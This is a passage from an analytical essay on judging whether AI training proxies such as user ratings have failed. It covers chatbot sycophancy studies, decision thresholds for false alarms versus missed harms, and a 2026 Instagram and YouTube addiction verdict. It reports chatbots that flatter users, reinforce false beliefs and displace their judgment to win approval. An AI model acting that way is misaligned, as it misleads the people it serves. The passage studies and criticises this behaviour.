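This is a small difference on an exploratory measure, and the two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people. The difference also isn't a judgment about the chatbot. Treating it as evidence of a missed preference assumes that users would rather have kept that satisfaction than felt so well understood. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether warnings about later effects would change people's choices, which would check the assumption directly.

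A later judgment does not protect people if the system has already changed the person making it. This happens to Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example, and it may have happened to the users in Sharma and colleagues' data who kept their false beliefs.

Giving people more information doesn't always help either. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but flattery changed their judgment of the conflict just as much. Knowing how a particular reply distorts the facts might protect people better than knowing its source, but someone has to detect the distortion first.

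Outside judges are not the ones being flattered, but they can share other errors. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were outsiders who were paid more for correct verdicts, yet they still accepted many wrong answers. The Reddit community has no stake in a quarrel but, like the chatbot, has usually heard only the poster's side. AI judges may inherit human weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained to recognise helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 artificial prompts designed to get an assistant to take over people's judgments or decisions. Selecting the replies the model scored highest neither reduced nor substantially increased the share that took over those judgments or decisions.

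The reply therefore works only if the added method fails for different reasons than the others. A later date or a different judge doesn't guarantee that. Testing the methods on responses with known faults can also help check this. If two methods keep missing the same faults, their agreement should count for little more than one opinion.

### Who chooses the methods

The choice of methods can decide the result, so it matters who chooses them, and at present that is usually the developer. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good, which gives testers more weight than they had in April 2025. But the company can change that weight again. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees in a message that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with a goal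 of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Regulators could choose the methods instead. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators require companies to audit models for sycophancy before release. An auditor has less to gain from a lenient list, but would still need to decide whether a chatbot should behave like a friend or an impartial adviser, and users want both. If users chose the methods, they might pick those that favour sycophantic chatbots, since participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the sycophantic chatbot most often when given a free choice. Whoever decides should at least fix the list before seeing the results. Otherwise they can add methods until one disagrees, or remove the one that does.

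When a well-chosen method finds harm, whether it has also found a missed preference depends on what the person wanted. Liang and colleagues' shoppers needed a particular feature and didn't get it, so the chatbot failed them by their own standard. Cheng and colleagues' participants are a less certain case. Many called the sycophantic model "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that they wanted an impartial opinion and thought they had received one. If so, they approved of the reply because they misjudged it, and an investigator could discard their approval.

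The people who chose flattery in Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison mostly said the chatbot understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. They seem to have known roughly what they were getting, so we can't dismiss their choice in the same way. If they would make the same choice after hearing about the possible harm to their social lives, anyone who still objects is applying a different standard, such as a view about what makes a life go well. The harm to the friend who never gets an apology also has to be judged by a different standard, based on what users owe other people.

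Asking people whether they would take back their approval once they knew about the harm would separate many of these cases. It works badly for someone with an adaptive preference, who may have learned not to mind the harm. It also works badly for the user who believes the neighbours are spying, because the belief the assistant encouraged would lead that user to reject the finding of harm.

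## Who should bear the cost of a wrong verdict

Some verdicts on a proxy will be wrong, whichever elicitation methods an investigator uses. The investigator may declare a failure where there was none (a false alarm) or miss a real one (a missed harm). Requiring more agreement among the methods before declaring a failure makes false alarms rarer and missed harms more common, so how much agreement to require depends on which error is worse and for whom.

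### Why economists guard against false alarms

Bernheim and colleagues, whose experiments compared ways of spotting mistaken choices, consider false positives (sound choices that a test marks as improvable) a bigger problem than false negatives. Part of their reason is technical. An economist can combine several tests and delete any choice that at least one of them flags, so one test can catch what another misses. But nothing in the procedure restores a choice that a test has wrongly deleted. If five tests each miss half of the bad choices and wrongly flag 10% of the good ones, and their errors are independent, together they miss only 3% of the bad choices but delete 41% of the good ones.

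This reasoning doesn't carry over neatly to proxies, because discarding an answer can help either side. If an investigator wrongly discards a thumbs-up, the remaining answers may agree on a failure that never happened, but wrongly discarding a user's later regret, perhaps as hindsight, may clear a system that did harm. The arithmetic therefore supports caution about discarding answers, but it doesn't justify leniency toward developers.

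Their other reason is that the principles of classical liberalism call for a high standard of proof when a planner uses evidence of bad choices to overrule what people have freely chosen. Bernheim defends the underlying presumption by arguing that a person's views about their own life come first because it is their life and nobody else can observe their experience directly. If an analyst and a well-informed person disagree about what makes a life good, Bernheim sees no objective basis for preferring the analyst's opinion.

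The political argument is persuasive about bans. Someone who enjoys a chatbot they know is flattering them has a serious complaint if an official takes it away on weak evidence. But a finding that a proxy failed may lead only to more testing, or to a change in a training reward that users never saw or chose. The argument supports a high standard of proof only to the extent that someone will use the finding to overrule users.

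### Evidence in proportion to the stakes

In philosophy of science, inductive risk is the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner made the classic argument about it in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of an ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

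We can turn this into a rule for proxies. Let *p* be the probability that the proxy has failed, *A* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed harm. Assume that a correct verdict costs nothing. Declaring a failure then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and not declaring one has an expected cost of *pM*. Declaring is the better choice when

(1 − *p*)*A* < *pM*, which is the same as *p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

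If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the investigator should declare a failure whenever its probability is above 0.1. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed harm, the threshold is 0.9.

The convergence criterion does not account for these consequences of a wrong verdict. In the earlier example of three elicitation methods, each 75% accurate, the investigator initially assigned a 35% probability to the user preferring reply *y* to the proxy's choice, *x*. The table shows, for each possible result, the probability that the proxy missed a real preference for *y*.

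| Methods favouring *y* | Probability of a missed preference | Convergence criterion | Threshold of 0.1 | Threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 77% | Failure | Declare | Don't declare |
| Two | 48% | No verdict | Declare | Don't declare |
| One | 16% | No verdict | Declare | Don't declare |
| None | 3% | No failure | Don't declare | Don't declare |

Requiring the methods to agree is too strict when a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, because even one dissenting method is then reason enough to act. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed harm, three mediocre methods can agree and still leave too much doubt, so the requirement is too lenient.

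A split is too weak as evidence to rule out a preference, so it doesn't justify the reply a defender of the strong version might make, that *p* is zero after any split. The figures in the table already account for the possibility that there was no preference to miss.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can avoid such decisions by reporting probabilities and letting others act on them. An investigator could likewise report a probability of 48% and leave the verdict to a regulator. Rudner had anticipated this objection and pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the evidence supports that figure.

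Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that these judgments come in as early as the classification of evidence. In research on whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours raises the risk of a false alarm but lowers the risk of missing a real harm. People who test chatbots make similar decisions. An investigator who counts a 15-point gap between two ratings as a disagreement will find more disagreements than one who requires 30 points, and under the convergence criterion more disagreements mean fewer findings of failure. A regulator who sees only the final probability can't correct for this, so investigators should report how they classified borderline cases.

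### Banning, retraining and investigating

A single threshold would make sense only if every finding led to the same response. Suppose that leaving a failing chatbot alone would cost its users 9 units of harm. Investigating a chatbot that turns out to be sound wastes 1 unit of effort, retraining it wastes 9, and banning it costs 81, mostly because people lose something they value. Assume too that any of these responses would prevent the harm, although an investigation does so only if someone acts on the results. These costs are invented, but they give the following thresholds, along with those for a harm ten times as bad:

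| Response | Cost if the system is sound | Threshold if the harm is 9 | Threshold if the harm is 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Retrain the model | 9 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Ban the product | 81 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

If the harm is the smaller one, a 48% chance of failure is easily enough to justify an investigation, not quite enough to justify retraining, and far from enough to justify a ban. If the harm is the larger one, the same 48% would justify even a ban if nothing milder would work. But if retraining would prevent the harm equally well, a ban is never the best response, however strong the evidence.

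Bernheim and colleagues' political argument fits the last row of the table. It applies little to the first row, because an investigation doesn't overrule anybody. Retraining falls in between. Some users will lose a style of reply they liked, but a company can restore the old model if the change was a mistake. OpenAI began to reverse its sycophantic update within days.

The formula adds up losses regardless of who bears them. A company pays for unnecessary retraining, while its users suffer most of the harm from a missed failure. If the company gives harm to users only a third of its full weight, its threshold for retraining rises from 0.5 to 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75. The company and its users could then agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to retrain. This is a good reason not to let a developer set the standard of proof for its own product. Users aren't neutral either, since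 a ban would hurt those who like the product but not those the product harms.

### Whether a split also blocks the developer's claim

A defender of the criterion can argue that it restrains developers as much as critics. The claims that a proxy failed and that it succeeded are both about whether people prefer what it selected, so if disagreement between elicitation methods blocks one claim, it must block the other. On this reasoning, OpenAI could not have claimed in April 2025 that people preferred its update, because some of its expert testers disliked what ordinary users had rated highly.

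The symmetry is a particular problem for the strong version. If a user had no preference between *x* and *y*, the proxy could neither miss nor satisfy one, so the higher score did that user no good. The user would also lose nothing they preferred if the company switched to *y*. So if other evidence counts against *x*, such as signs that it deceives people, a company that accepts the strong version can't defend *x* by saying that users want it.

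But holding both claims to the same standard still favors the company if its system is already in use. When neither side can prove its case, the system stays in use and the company keeps the revenue. Similarly, in the earlier trade of rice for beans, the test gave no reason to reverse whatever had already happened. A company can gain this advantage by releasing a system before anyone has tested it.

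The symmetry argument therefore removes the excuse only where the developer has to make a claim to proceed, as when it advertises that users prefer its new model or has to justify a release to a regulator. Elsewhere, an inconclusive result still favours whoever deployed the system. Requiring developers to show success first would change this. In the example with three methods, even a two-to-one split in favour of *x* gives only a 48% chance that the user preferred *x*, so a developer that had to show success to be more likely than not would fail after any split. That rule would also delay many harmless improvements, and the people who would have enjoyed them would lose out.

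### A verdict on a product that its user kept choosing

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury had to decide whether Instagram and YouTube had harmed a 20-year-old woman who had kept going back to them. The plaintiff, whom court documents call K.G.M. and her lawyers call Kaley, said she had become addicted to both as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. US law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

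At the trial, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, according to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). He assumed that people do more of what is useful to them, though he said he had stopped giving teams goals for time spent. Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked whether doing something more could also be a sign of addiction. Zuckerberg accepted that it could, but did not think this applied to Instagram.

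The defence relied heavily on Kaley's own choices and statements. YouTube's lawyer, Luis Li, told jurors that users could switch off or adjust every feature Kaley complained of (Huamani and Ortutay, *Google lawyer on YouTube*, 2026). She had watched YouTube for an average of 29 minutes a day over five years, and had said under oath that she wasn't addicted to it. Li added that neither her father nor her therapist had seen her as an addict (Bloomberg, *YouTube Lawyer Sees No Addiction From Half Hour of Videos*, 2026). Meta focused more on causation, arguing that her troubles came from a difficult home life and had begun before she used Instagram.

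Kaley had also testified that she used Instagram rather than Facebook because she liked what she saw there. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), which sent the case to trial, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that a jury could still consider the features that affected her continued use. Her reason for starting might be relevant to what caused her injury, but there was also evidence about how Instagram had interacted with her over time.

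An investigator using the convergence criterion would probably have reached no verdict. Kaley's continued use and some of her statements favoured the platforms, but she also testified that YouTube had contributed to a social media addiction. She kept using YouTube when other users bullied her there, and told the court that "being off of it bothered me more than the comments and the bullying" (Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Jury Hears Closing Arguments in Social Media Addiction Trial*). That could be read as either a preference for staying or a symptom of addiction.

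The jury did not have to choose between these readings. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) asked whether Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and whether its negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm". It also asked whether Meta knew, or should have known, that users would not realise the danger, but it did not ask what Kaley had preferred. The jury answered yes to every question. The question about users realising the danger resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule for discarding choices that rest on a misunderstanding, because a user who doesn't know about a danger hasn't accepted it.

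In a California civil trial, the side with the burden of proof has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 200. Obligation to Prove*. In the formula above, that is a threshold of 0.5, which would be right if the two errors were equally bad. Punitive damages require stronger proof. The *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* asked whether Kaley had proved malice, oppression or fraud by "clear and convincing evidence", which *CACI No. 201. Highly Probable* (2025) explains as a high probability. The jury found that she had and awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% and Google for the rest.

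The jurors split 10 to 2 on the questions about negligence and harm, according to the Daily Journal article *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million*. California required only nine of the twelve to agree. A unanimity rule would have left those questions undecided.

The verdict may be overturned. Kuhl refused a new trial in June, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley regardless of its content, according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. Meta appealed in July and Google said it would too, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A psychiatrist who had treated Kaley testified that social media played some part in her depression and anxiety but was not the main issue. The claim also concerned a child, and Bernheim's presumption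 in favour of people's own judgment is much weaker for a nine-year-old on Instagram than for an adult. The case shows only that a court can judge a design harmful without first deciding what the user wanted. The jury did not find that time spent was a bad proxy in general.

Kaley's case also shows how long the default can protect a product. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and she had the burden of proof. Later cases led to quicker changes, but through settlements, which involve no finding of harm. *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that in August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every US state and territory and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers.

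European law puts more of the burden on the company. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission objects that TikTok did not adequately assess how features such as infinite scroll and autoplay could harm users' wellbeing. The finding is preliminary, and it concerns a duty to assess risks rather than proven harm to any particular user. Under such a duty, a company could not use disagreement between its elicitation methods as a reason to carry on, and would have to find out whether the method that reported a problem was right.
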